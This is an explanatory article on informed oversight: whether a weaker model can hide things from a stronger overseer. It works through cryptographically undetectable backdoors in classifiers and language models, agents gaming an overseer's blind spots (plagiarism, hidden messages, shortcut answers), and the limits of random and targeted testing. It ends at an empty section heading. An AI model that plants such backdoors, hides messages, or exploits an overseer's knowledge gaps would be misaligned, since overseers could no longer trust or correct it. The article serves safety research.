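# Whether a more capable overseer can be fooled by what a weaker model knows

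## What the question asks and the concepts needed to answer it

In AI safety, oversight means evaluating what another party has produced and acting on the verdict by accepting the work, sending it back, or withdrawing the system that made it. As AI systems take over more of this evaluation, an obvious policy is to assign it to the most capable system available, on the assumption that a weaker one could hardly fool it. Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that assumption, because a cheap phone can keep a message secret from a government with warehouses of computers, without being better than the government at anything. The question is to what extent a weaker AI model can likewise hide things from a more capable overseer that checks the model or its output.

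In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside firm. The classifier uses a customer's name, age, income, address and requested sum to approve or refuse the loan. The bank tests it on applications held back from training and finds its accuracy acceptable. But the firm has put in a backdoor, a planted change that makes the model behave differently on inputs only the planter can readily produce. The firm can now sell a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers how to alter the last few digits of the requested sum so that the classifier approves the loan. The altered application is a trigger, and the secret that lets the firm work out the alteration is the backdoor key.

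In the original story, the bank outsources partly because it lacks the computers and expertise. Suppose instead that it has a million times the firm's computing power and better engineers. The firm is then the agent and the bank is the overseer. It is not obvious that the bank is any safer in this case.

### Stronger in what, fooled about what

"Stronger" can mean three things. The bank may have more computation, so it can run more steps before deciding. It may have more skill, meaning better methods, perhaps including algorithms nobody else has thought of. Or it may have more information about this particular classifier, such as the random numbers the firm drew when training began. The bank has more computation and skill than the firm but less information, because the firm knows one number, the key, that the bank does not. With that key, the bank could expose the backdoor using only a laptop.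 AI safety researchers call the general difficulty of judging work without knowing what its maker knew the informed oversight problem.

"Fooled" is just as vague. The bank might miss that a flaw exists. It might fail to find an input that shows the flaw, even if it has good reason to suspect one. Or it might fail to notice when somebody uses the flaw, and approve a doctored application. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. A leaked email from the firm would prove that a backdoor exists, but the bank still wouldn't know which applications trigger it. Conversely, the bank might find a slightly altered application that flips the verdict and still not know whether anyone planted the weakness, since honestly trained classifiers often have such weaknesses too.

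The answer also depends on what the overseer is allowed to see. With black-box access it can only submit inputs and see outputs, while white-box access gives it the full description of the model, including every weight. Some other work on backdoors uses these two terms for the attacker's access instead. An overseer with the weights can also run the model, so a backdoor that goes undetected under white-box inspection will also go undetected under black-box testing. Neither kind of access includes the training history, which is the record of the data, code, random numbers and intermediate weights that produced the model.

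### What extra strength buys

A secret key is a string of random bits. A 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible values, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. An overseer that tries $10^{20}$ keys a second needs $3.4 \times 10^{18}$ seconds to try them all, which is about $10^{11}$ years. An overseer a million times faster still needs about $10^{5}$ years. The agent can cancel that improvement by adding 20 random bits to the key, for a total of 148, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million.

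Now suppose the firm had no key and had instead buried a bad rule in a lot of messy code, and that reading the code takes a thousand times the effort of writing it. A bank with a million times the firm's resources could read it all using a thousandth of its capacity. Whenever checking takes a fixed multiple of the effort of planting, a sufficiently stronger overseer can do the checking. Other cases fall between this one and the one with the key. If the number of steps needed for checking is the square of the number used for planting, an agent that uses $10^{6}$ steps forces the overseer to use $10^{12}$, which a millionfold lead just covers. An agent that uses $10^{7}$ steps forces more checking than that lead covers, but it has to keep doing more work itself to widen the gap.

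Skill differs from computation because a better method can replace guessing altogether. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working largely alone for about 60 hours, had found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) recounts that the work needed to recover a key for the smallest test version fell from about $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million, and that the designers withdrew the scheme from the standards process of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A method that halved the effective length of the 128-bit key above would let the original overseer finish in a fifth of a second with no extra hardware.

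So a guarantee against skilled overseers has to rule out every better method, including the undiscovered ones. Cryptographers have definitions for this.

### Efficient tests and hidden differences

Complexity theorists measure how the number of steps in a computation grows with the size $n$ of the problem. For a key, $n$ is the length in bits. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of $n$, say $n^3$. At $n = 128$ that is about two million steps, while the number of steps needed to try every key has 39 digits. A million times a polynomial is still a polynomial, so a theorem about every polynomial-time overseer covers one with a million times the weaker model's computing power. It also covers more skilled overseers, because it applies to every polynomial-time algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet.

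Next comes a measure of how well a test works. Someone hands the overseer a model $M$, either honest or tampered with, and the overseer runs a test $T$ that outputs 1 for "tampered". The test's advantage is

$$\left|\Pr[T(M)=1 \mid M \text{ tampered}] - \Pr[T(M)=1 \mid M \text{ honest}]\right|.$$

Advantage ranges from 0, when a test is no better than guessing, to 1, when it is always right. Cryptographers call an advantage negligible if, for every fixed power $c$, it drops below $1/n^c$ once $n$ is large enough. So $2^{-n}$ is negligible and $1/n^2$ is not. This distinction matters because an overseer may be able to repeat a test on fresh models from the same source. If the test has advantage $1/n^2$, the overseer can run it a small multiple of $n^4$ times, count the verdicts, and be nearly sure of the answer. If the advantage is negligible, no polynomial number of repetitions is enough.

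Two sources of models are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test has only a negligible advantage at telling them apart. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if the backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable from honest ones. Goldwasser and colleagues define an honest model as one produced by the training procedure that the client asked for.

Statistical indistinguishability is a stricter relation and puts no limit on the overseer's running time. It uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$,

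$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|,$$

where $x$ runs over all possible models. (For continuous weights an integral replaces the sum.) This number equals the largest advantage that any test can have, however long it runs. If the distance is 0.02 and tampering is as likely as not, an overseer with unlimited time guesses right at most 51% of the time. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a guarantee of this kind for a restricted class of networks.

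The two relations can differ as much as possible. For example, a program that stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million bits can produce only $2^{128}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings. The distance between its output and true randomness is therefore almost exactly 1, and an overseer with unlimited time could tell them apart by trying every seed. But if the program is well designed, nobody knows an efficient test that does noticeably better than guessing.

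Such programs exist if one-way functions do. A one-way function is quick to compute but infeasible to undo. Given $f(x)$ for a random $x$, every polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding any input that $f$ maps to that value. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, since undoing it means factoring the product. One-way functions can also be used to build digital signatures (codes that anyone can check but only the keyholder can produce), and, as Bogdanov and colleagues note, they are enough to build backdoors that an overseer with black-box access cannot detect.

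### What "provably" rests on

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly, which is also unproven. Cryptographers therefore prove conditional results by showing how to convert any efficient overseer that detects the backdoor into an efficient algorithm for a problem that people have long failed to solve. The guarantee that no efficient overseer can detect the backdoor holds only if that problem is in fact hard.

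For white-box backdoors, the most important such problem is Learning With Errors, or LWE. As *TAPAS* (2025), a collection of datasets for attacking LWE, states the problem, the solver receives many pairs $(\mathbf{a}, b)$ with $b = \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{s} + e$, all modulo a number $q$, where $e$ is a small random error, and must recover the secret vector $\mathbf{s}$. School algebra would be enough to find $\mathbf{s}$ without the errors, but with them, under suitable conditions, no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time on an ordinary or quantum computer. Goldwasser and colleagues use a continuous variant, CLWE. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey of such assumptions, lists a classical reduction from LWE to CLWE by Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, so an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give one for LWE. Another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues depends on planted clique, the problem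 of finding a large, fully connected group of points hidden in a random network.

Confidence in any such assumption comes from failed attempts to refute it, and in autumn 2026 AI systems made a great many attempts, some of which succeeded. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two standard hardness hypotheses with an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered and a proof that Claude checked in the proof assistant Lean. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps, and the new one takes $n^{1.9992}$. For all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the distance between every two points of a network, the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995. These are major results in complexity theory, but both problems already had polynomial-time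 algorithms, so the results don't affect an assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm exists at all. The speedups are also small. Leaving constant factors aside, the 3SUM improvement on a list of a billion numbers is under 2%.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis later that month is more relevant here. Under that hypothesis, 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of small logical constraints on $n$ variables, takes time that is fully exponential in $n$. OpenAI and Anthropic each produced a faster algorithm. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ and show that an older, slightly weaker hypothesis from 1990 is consistent with it and can replace the refuted one in most uses. The new running time still grows much faster than any polynomial, which is all that one-way functions require.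 Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, so it doesn't help at any practical size.

The attacks on RSA, a public-key system whose security depends on factoring, were practical but applied to old keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company's agents, working with cryptographers, made it cheaper to forge signatures under 1024-bit keys and found a cheaper way to factor such keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, according to the same report. RSA users expect progress against any fixed key length and respond by using longer keys. The backdoor theorems do not depend on RSA. The black-box theorems can use any one-way function, and LWE is a different problem from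 factoring.

An unexpected attack on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) would do the most damage, since LWE is a lattice problem. In November, Anthropic released a surprising quantum algorithm for structured lattices, which underlie several of NIST's new standards and have extra algebraic symmetry that makes cryptography faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a review group of cryptographers, puts the running time at $n^{O(\log n)}$ for a fixed number of structured components, where $n$ is the size of each. That is only a little above polynomial, but at the sizes in use, even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the algorithm has an advantage only at extremely large $n$, whereas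 the standards stop at 1024.

Plain LWE has no such symmetry. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better attack, classical or quantum, on mainstream unstructured systems, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence in their favor. It is probably the best recent evidence, because a capable attacker examined both kinds of lattice and made progress on only one. However, *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) comes close to an attack on LWE. It presents an algorithm, found mainly by ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, for a closely related problem. The algorithm does not carry over to LWE because it needs a quasipolynomial number of quantum samples, and the known reductions from LWE supply only polynomially many. A version that needed few enough samples would be an attack on LWE.

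On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The finding is hard to assess because the companies have not disclosed the schemes or methods involved. They say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and urge a faster move to them, which suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key systems such as RSA and elliptic curves. If so, neither LWE nor one-way functions in general are in danger. But Bogdanov and colleagues had written earlier in the year that neural networks had compromised no standardized cryptographic primitive, "nor are they expected to", and that expectation now looks too optimistic. The models finding these weaknesses are the kind of system that would serve as a more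 capable overseer.

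## Why a more capable evaluator can know less about one output

The bank was checking a whole model, but the same difficulty appears when an overseer grades a single output. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the informed oversight problem in this form in March 2016. An agent $A$ receives a task $x$ and produces an output $y$. A more capable overseer $B$ looks at both and gives a score $B(x,y)$, which is $A$'s reward in training. The user cares instead about the output's actual value, $U(x,y)$. Training makes $A$ better at getting high scores, which benefits the user only to the extent that high-scoring outputs are valuable.

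### The argument from ability

There is a reasonable argument that a more capable overseer's scores should be good enough. $B$ doesn't have to be right about every output, as long as $A$ can't predict where $B$ will be wrong. Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, expresses this as the condition that $B$'s score is an efficient estimate of $U$ relative to $A$. If $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the expectation given everything $A$ knows, the condition amounts to

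$$\mathbb{E}_A[B(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_A[U(x,y)] \quad \text{for every } y \text{ that } A \text{ could produce.}$$

When it holds, the output that $A$ expects to score best is also the one it expects to be most valuable. $B$ may badly overrate some essay, but $A$ doesn't know which one, so it can't aim for it. And if $A$ could spot a mistake in $B$'s scoring, $B$ should already have spotted it, since $B$ is better at everything.

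The argument fails at that last step. In producing $y$, perhaps by reading a source, running a long search or drawing a random number, $A$ learned facts about $y$ that $B$ may never come across. $B$ is capable enough to have learned those facts by following the same process, but it starts from the finished output. Suppose $A$ knows that a particular $y$ is worth 0.1 and that $B$ will give it 0.9. The equation then fails at that $y$, and training pushes $A$ towards producing it.

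Christiano's original example was plagiarism. $B$ asks $A$ for an original story, and $A$ copies one from an obscure book. $B$ may be the better writer and critic, but it has not read that book, and the story is good. This is a fairly mild case, because a strong enough overseer could search every book in existence for matching passages. The search is large but fixed in size, and $A$ can make it much larger only by disguising what it copied.

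jessicat gives two examples in which the search can grow much faster. In one of them $A$ solves a Sudoku puzzle and outputs only part of the solution, and the user wants a part that extends to a full solution. $B$ can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions disagree with the cells $A$ has filled in. (The puzzle must have many solutions, and it must be far bigger than the newspaper kind, which a laptop can finish at once.) It may seem odd that $B$ could solve a puzzle and yet be unable to complete somebody else's start on it. But a simple shifting pattern fills an empty grid of any size, whereas deciding whether a partly filled grid can be completed is NP-complete, which means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

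In the other example, the user wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If $B$ can't tell a clean picture from one with a message in it, it has to give both the same score. A later section covers the theory of steganography, which deals with whether anyone can hide messages that well.

### Proofs of goodness and proofs of badness

jessicat also reduces each example to a one-way function $O$, such as the standard hash function SHA-256. In the version that corresponds to the Sudoku, the user wants a string $y$ that equals $O(111x)$ for some $x$, where $111x$ means three ones followed by $x$. In the version that corresponds to the cat pictures, the user wants a string that does not equal $O(111x)$ for any short $x$. $B$ can't recognise such strings in either version, however clever it is, provided that $x$ is too long to guess.

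Despite their apparent symmetry, the two versions differ in a way that matters a great deal for incentives, according to a comment on *Informed oversight*, Arbital's copy of the same article. In the first version, $A$ can prove that its answer is good by revealing $x$, and $B$ can check the proof with a single computation. The rest of the Sudoku grid can serve as a proof in the same way. $B$ can therefore announce that it will give no reward without a proof, and an agent that has done the work loses nothing by complying.

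In the second version only badness has a short proof. An agent that cheated could reveal the $x$ it used, but that would incriminate it. An honest agent that picked $y$ at random has nothing to reveal. Its answer is almost certainly fine. If "short" means 128 bits, at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{256}$ possible SHA-256 outputs are bad, so a random string is bad with probability at most $2^{-128}$. But $B$ can't tell that the string was random, so if it demands a proof of innocence, it punishes honest agents as well as cheaters. Plagiarism and hidden messages have the same asymmetry. For example, naming the source book can expose a copied passage, but no short document can show that a story wasn't copied.

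As the same comment notes, most real work has many arguments for and against it. The hard part is finding the arguments against it when the agent that knows them has a reason to withhold them. The obvious approaches are rewarding the agent for explanations and having a second agent argue against the first. Both come up later, in the section on making the agent show its work.

Taking the choice away from $A$ easily fixes the problem for the random string. $B$ could supply the random bits itself, or the two could generate them jointly. jessicat doubts that this fix extends to very different problems. Producing a random string doesn't require an agent's skill, but a story or a computer program has to depend on choices that the agent makes.

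### A toy model with an oracle

Christiano also had a toy model in which the bad answers have the form $O(zxx)$. To give it specific numbers, let $O$ scramble 200-bit strings, sending each to a different 200-bit string. Anybody can query $O$, but nobody can run it backwards. A second public function gives every 200-bit string a random 20-bit label. The task $x$ is one of these labels, and $A$ must find a string $y$ with that label.

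The model also contains a shortcut. Writing $x$ twice after any 160-bit string $z$ and scrambling the result produces a string, $O(zxx)$, that always carries the label $x$. The user wants an answer found by honest search and regards anything made with the shortcut as worthless, much as a publisher regards a copied story.

An honest agent tries random strings until one has the right label, which takes about $2^{20}$ (a million) queries. A cheating agent picks any $z$ and makes one query. $B$ can confirm with one query that the label is right, but it is right in both cases. To rule out cheating, $B$ has to scramble $zxx$ for each of the $2^{160}$ (about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$) possible values of $z$. An overseer that makes $10^{20}$ queries a second could do the honest task itself in about $10^{-14}$ seconds, but it would need about $5 \times 10^{20}$ years to check that $A$ did it honestly.

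Even perfectly calibrated scoring doesn't help. Suppose an honest answer is worth 1, a cheating one is worth −1, and $B$ correctly estimates that 10% of answers are cheats. Its best estimate for every correctly labelled string is then 0.8, so cheating scores as well as honest search and takes a millionth of the work. As training moves agents towards the shortcut, the average value drops and $B$ lowers its estimate to match, until every such string, honest or not, scores −1. $B$'s scores are accurate on average throughout, but an honest answer never scores higher than a cheating one.

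An agent that knows where $B$'s blind spots are can exploit them deliberately, whereas $B$ working alone would run into them only by accident. This answers an objection that came up when Christiano discussed the problem with other researchers. The objection was that an overseer doing all the work itself would also sometimes make choices with consequences it hadn't foreseen, so the agent shouldn't be held to a higher standard. In the model, about $2^{180}$ strings carry the label $x$, and only $2^{160}$ of them come from the shortcut. If $B$ searched for itself, it would find a bad string about one time in a million, while an agent that prefers the shortcut finds one every time.

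Since the bad answers are so rare, one might try to reward $A$ for variety. Taylor's *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* proposes scoring the whole probability distribution $p$ from which $A$ draws its outputs, and the objective can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[B(x,y)] - \lambda\, D(p\,\|\,q).$$

$q$ is a reference distribution, $D$ measures how far $p$ departs from it, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that departure is penalised. The unique best choice of $p$ makes $p(y)$ proportional to $q(y)\,e^{B(x,y)/\lambda}$. If $q$ is uniform, $A$ does best by giving equal probability to answers that $B$ rates equally. In the toy model, honest search has about 180 bits of entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the answers are), while the shortcut with a random $z$ has 160. An agent that truly maximised the objective would therefore search honestly.

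Christiano raised two difficulties in the discussion below the proposal. Somebody has to measure the entropy during training, but an estimator that can't distinguish $O(zxx)$ from other strings can't detect that $A$'s answers all come from a small subset of the possibilities, and $A$ may still settle on the shortcut with a random $z$. Taylor suggested having $A$ make its random choices in a reversible form so that $B$ could determine the entropy, but agreed that this would not work for the one-way-function example.

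The other difficulty remains even if $B$ can measure entropy perfectly, because bad answers can be common. A sound plan may be tightly constrained, while a plan with one subtle bug leaves a lot of freedom in the other steps. If a task has $2^{10}$ sound plans and $2^{30}$ plans with a hidden bug, an agent that spreads its answers evenly across all of them will produce a sound one about once in a million tries.

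### Requiring the overseer to know what the agent knows

All of these failures happen because $A$ knows something that $B$ doesn't. jessicat considers letting $B$ see $A$'s thought processes as well as its output, which would give $B$ the missing facts if $B$ understood enough about how $A$ thinks. In a series of posts published by early 2019, Christiano turned this into a stricter requirement on the overseer. $B$ must be more capable than $A$ in general and must also know every particular thing that $A$ knows.

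His definition avoids the question of what knowledge is by asking whom an observer would trust. Let $\mathbb{E}$ be the observer's expectations, $\mathbb{E}_B$ the overseer's and $\mathbb{E}_A$ the agent's. The overseer epistemically dominates the agent if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about what the two of them believe,

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_B,\mathbb{E}_A)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_B[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_B,\mathbb{E}_A)\big].$$

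In other words, whatever the observer learns about both sets of beliefs, the observer still expects $X$ to match the overseer's estimate. Suppose the overseer puts the chance that a cat picture contains a message at 5%, and the observer learns that the agent puts it at 99%. Any sensible observer would side with the agent, because the agent made the picture. So this overseer does not dominate the agent, no matter how much better it is at analysing images.

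Dominance repairs the argument from ability. Suppose $A$ picks output $y_1$ over $y_2$ because $B$ scores it higher, and $B$'s score is its honest estimate of $U$. Then, whatever $\Phi$ the observer has learned about what $A$ believes,

$$\mathbb{E}[U(y_1)-U(y_2) \mid \Phi] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_B[U(y_1)-U(y_2)] \mid \Phi\big] \ge 0.$$

So the observer has no reason to think that $A$ chose the worse output, even after accounting for everything $A$ knows. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent proposes a computer design with a backdoor. If the agent has good reason to think the backdoor would work, an overseer that dominates the agent knows about the backdoor too.

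The agent's beliefs here include any that one could reasonably infer from its computation, including ones it wouldn't admit to. Otherwise an agent could pass by not reporting them. Lucky guesses don't count. If one agent is convinced that P = NP and another that P ≠ NP, one of them must be right, but an observer has no reason to defer to either.

This is a lot to ask, and Christiano did not claim to have an overseer that satisfies it. He did hope that $B$ would need only slightly more computing power than $A$, provided it could use $A$'s computation as a hint. In the toy model, if $B$ has a complete log of $A$'s queries, it can read $zxx$ from the log instead of trying $2^{160}$ candidates.

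A neural network's computation is much harder to read than a query log, so some researchers asked whether $B$ could avoid the problem by giving a low score to anything it didn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. An overseer that rejected them all would be safe from that kind of trick but would get much less out of the agent, and its developers would fall behind less careful competitors. There is also no clear line between the actions $B$ understands and the rest, since every action has some consequences that $B$ can foresee and some that it can't.

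Christiano thought an overseer could dominate a model without completely reverse-engineering it. If complete reverse-engineering were necessary, one might as well write the model by hand. Fitting a line to data by computer, for example, is far easier than choosing the coefficients oneself, yet the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks. He was more concerned about methods that work but are opaque. Suppose $A$ produces mathematical conjectures, and every one that $B$ manages to check turns out to be true. This is equally consistent with $A$'s conjectures being true in general and with their being true only where $B$ can check, so more checking of the same kind can't distinguish the two. Christiano considered the second possibility catastrophic only if $A$ was building up trust to exploit later, but an overseer would have to see inside $A$ to find that out.

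An overseer that knows everything the agent knows may still not know enough. Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, argues that a harmful strategy could be worked out during training and then stored in the finished model as something like a lookup table. A lookup table has no beliefs for the overseer to dominate, so the overseer has to dominate the whole training process. For example, the bank's classifier approves doctored applications without representing the fact that somebody planted a backdoor. The firm knows about the backdoor, so the bank would have to dominate the firm.

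Training rewards whatever scores well, so it can also lead a model into a line of thought that happens to exploit a flaw in the overseer's judgment, without the model or its developers knowing. One suggestion was to inspect the model repeatedly as it develops, find the last version the overseer could still evaluate reliably, and retrain from there. That would work only if training changes the model gradually enough for the overseer to notice the exploitation before losing the ability to judge the model.

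## What testing can and cannot rule out

Few overseers can read a model's computation well enough to learn everything the model knows, so most oversight starts with tests. The bank runs the firm's classifier on a batch of applications and checks the outputs. The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on how rare the flaw is and how the bank chose the batch.

### Random tests

Suppose that a share $p$ of inputs triggers the flaw, and that the overseer draws $N$ test inputs at random and recognises the flaw whenever it appears. (This is generous, because a wrongly approved loan can look much like a rightly approved one.) All $N$ tests miss the flaw with probability

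$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

The chance of a miss falls to 5% when $N$ is about $3/p$. More generally, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that $\ln(1/\eta)/p$ tests bring it down to $\eta$. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence therefore only raises the number of tests from $3/p$ to about $7/p$. Rarer flaws increase the number far more. If one input in a million triggers the flaw, the bank needs 3 million tests, which it could probably run overnight. If the share is $2^{-128}$, it needs about $10^{39}$, as much work as trying every 128-bit key three times.

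By the same formula, a bank that has tried 10,000 random applications without seeing the flaw can be 95% confident that the flaw affects fewer than 3 in 10,000. If the bank handles a million applications a year, the flaw could still cause nearly 300 bad verdicts annually.

### Tests with better aim

A tester can use *importance sampling*, which means drawing inputs from a distribution $Q$ under which failures are more common than under the real distribution $P$, and weighting each failure $x$ by $P(x)/Q(x)$. A failing input that is a thousand times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$ counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as $Q$ can produce every failing input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares this to training a model on deliberately difficult inputs, since both use a narrower distribution to find bad behaviour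 sooner.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimates of harmful output as 10,000 ordinary ones. To study much rarer events, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, altered a language model's weights to make a chosen behaviour more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the alteration. In their most easily verified tests, on behaviours with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the extra training. A gain of that size would reduce the work of three billion tests to that of about four million.

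However, the method needs access to the weights and a score that rises as the model gets closer to the behaviour, even before the behaviour has ever appeared. Someone who plants a flaw on purpose can make sure that there is no such score, most simply by using a password. In a warm-up to their main construction, Goldwasser and colleagues divide the numbers that make up an input into $n$ groups and check whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values. The backdoor opens if the $n$ results match a secret string of $n$ random bits. With $n = 128$, any given input matches with probability $2^{-128}$, but the planter can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group.

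An input that gets 127 of the 128 bits right produces the same output as one that gets them all wrong, so the tester can't tell when a guess is close. Each test rules out only one password. After $m$ tests, however cleverly chosen, the chance of having hit the right one is at most $m/2^{128}$, which for $10^{30}$ tests is about three in a billion. Srivastava proves the corresponding bound, $m$ times $p$, for a broader family of randomly chosen trigger sets. Both bounds hold even if the overseer can compute without limit between tests, as long as the number of tests is limited.

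A password is no use against an overseer that can read the model, because the secret string is in the code. The password is also easy to steal, since someone who sees enough doctored inputs can work out what they have in common and make more. To avoid both problems, the planter needs a check that only the planter can pass, even if others can read it.

### A check that only the planter can pass

A digital signature scheme consists of three algorithms. The first generates a signing key, which its owner keeps private, and a verification key, which anyone may have. The second uses the signing key to produce a signature for a message. The third uses the verification key to accept or reject a signature on a message. Phones use such a scheme to check software updates. A thief who extracts the verification key from a phone still can't sign an update that other phones would install.

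A forger gets the verification key and can request signatures on any messages, choosing each request based on earlier answers. It wins if it produces a valid message-signature pair that it didn't receive, even a new signature on a message that was already signed. The signature scheme is secure if every polynomial-time forger wins with only negligible probability.

Goldwasser and colleagues put the verification algorithm beside an ordinary classifier $h$. They read each input as three parts: a message $w$, a single bit $y$, and a string $\sigma$ as long as a signature. The backdoored classifier is

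$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The signing key is the backdoor key. To get a particular applicant approved, the firm sets $y$ to the value for approval, signs $(w,y)$, and writes the signature over $\sigma$. If signatures are $n$ bits long, at most $n+1$ bits of the input change. Common signatures are several hundred bits long, so one would not fit in the last few digits of a loan request, but it would fit in the fine detail of a photograph or a long document.

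Suppose the bank has an efficient tester that finds, with more than negligible probability, an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ disagree. A forger who has only the verification key could use that tester as follows.

1. Take an honestly trained $h$ and attach the check to it. This needs only the verification key.
2. Run the tester on the result, and look at every input it tries.
3. When the two classifiers disagree on an input, read off $(w,y)$ and $\sigma$.

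The backdoored classifier can disagree with the honest one only on inputs where the signature check accepts. A tester who finds such an input without the signing key has forged the signature $\sigma$, and if the scheme is secure, an efficient tester can do this with only negligible probability. The two classifiers give the same answers on all other inputs, so the tester's advantage at telling them apart is no greater than its chance of forging a signature.

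The theorem holds for every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. It covers any polynomial-time overseer, adaptive or not, with black-box access. But the guarantee depends on the security of the signature scheme the planter picked. For example, a planter who relied on the smallest test version of HAWK would have lost the guarantee in July.

The planter in the theorem also adds the signature check by hand, and the proof gives no reason to think ordinary training would ever produce one. The theorem shows that clean test results cannot rule out a deliberate backdoor, but it does not show how often models that nobody tampered with contain anything comparable.

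### Backdoors that can be seen but not set off

The reduction would still hold if the forger gave the tester the complete code of $\tilde h$, including the verification key. So even if the bank's engineers find the check in the code and understand it perfectly, they can't construct an input that passes it. Searches guided by the weights also fail, because a successful one would be a way to forge signatures.

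The engineers are much better off than a black-box tester in other ways. They know that the check exists, and if it stands apart from the rest of the classifier they can delete it. They can also run it on each incoming application and catch doctored ones as they arrive. Of the three tasks that an overseer might fail at, only finding a trigger remains infeasible. (The next section deals with backdoors that hide in the weights themselves.)

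Finding the check may not reveal its purpose. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) attached signature checks to image classifiers, both to attack them and to protect them. An owner can use such a check as a watermark, proving that a stolen model is theirs by showing that it gives prearranged wrong answers to signed inputs. A firm caught with a signature check in its loan classifier could therefore say that it was only a watermark. The bank could not refute this by showing that the check changes verdicts, because a watermark does too.

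Signatures also protect the firm from its customers. If the backdoor used a password instead, somebody who had bought a few doctored applications might set up a rival profile-cleaning service. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing doctored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Their definition compares an assisted attacker, who has the model and can ask the keyholder to doctor any inputs it chooses, with an unassisted attacker, who has only the model. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs that the model classifies differently, and the assisted attacker may not submit a doctored input it got from the keyholder. For every efficient assisted attacker, there must be an efficient unassisted one that succeeds almost as often. The definition has to be comparative because many classifiers have weaknesses that anybody can find, even without a backdoor.

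The proof has two cases. If the assisted attacker's new input contains a valid signature, the attacker has forged it, which happens with negligible probability. If it doesn't, the attacker has found some other weakness, and the keyholder's help was unnecessary because an unassisted attacker could have generated its own pair of keys, put its own verification key into the model, and doctored the inputs itself. So a bank that intercepts a thousand doctored applications has strong evidence of fraud, but the triggers in them don't help it make a new one.

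Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. A defender cannot trigger their backdoors even with full access to the weights and automated red-teaming, a systematic search for inputs that make a model misbehave. They acknowledge that inspecting the weights can reveal the backdoors, though less easily than it reveals some earlier designs. If red-teaming finds nothing in a language model from an untrusted source, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor of this sort.

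A backdoor that uses no cryptography can also be easier to suspect than to find. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* is a benchmark of language models with backdoors planted by poisoning, which means only through the training examples. Some of the methods it evaluates can flag a poisoned model, but none reliably recovers the backdoor. No theorem rules out recovering these backdoors, and better methods may well succeed.

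### Audits of a model that its owner can change

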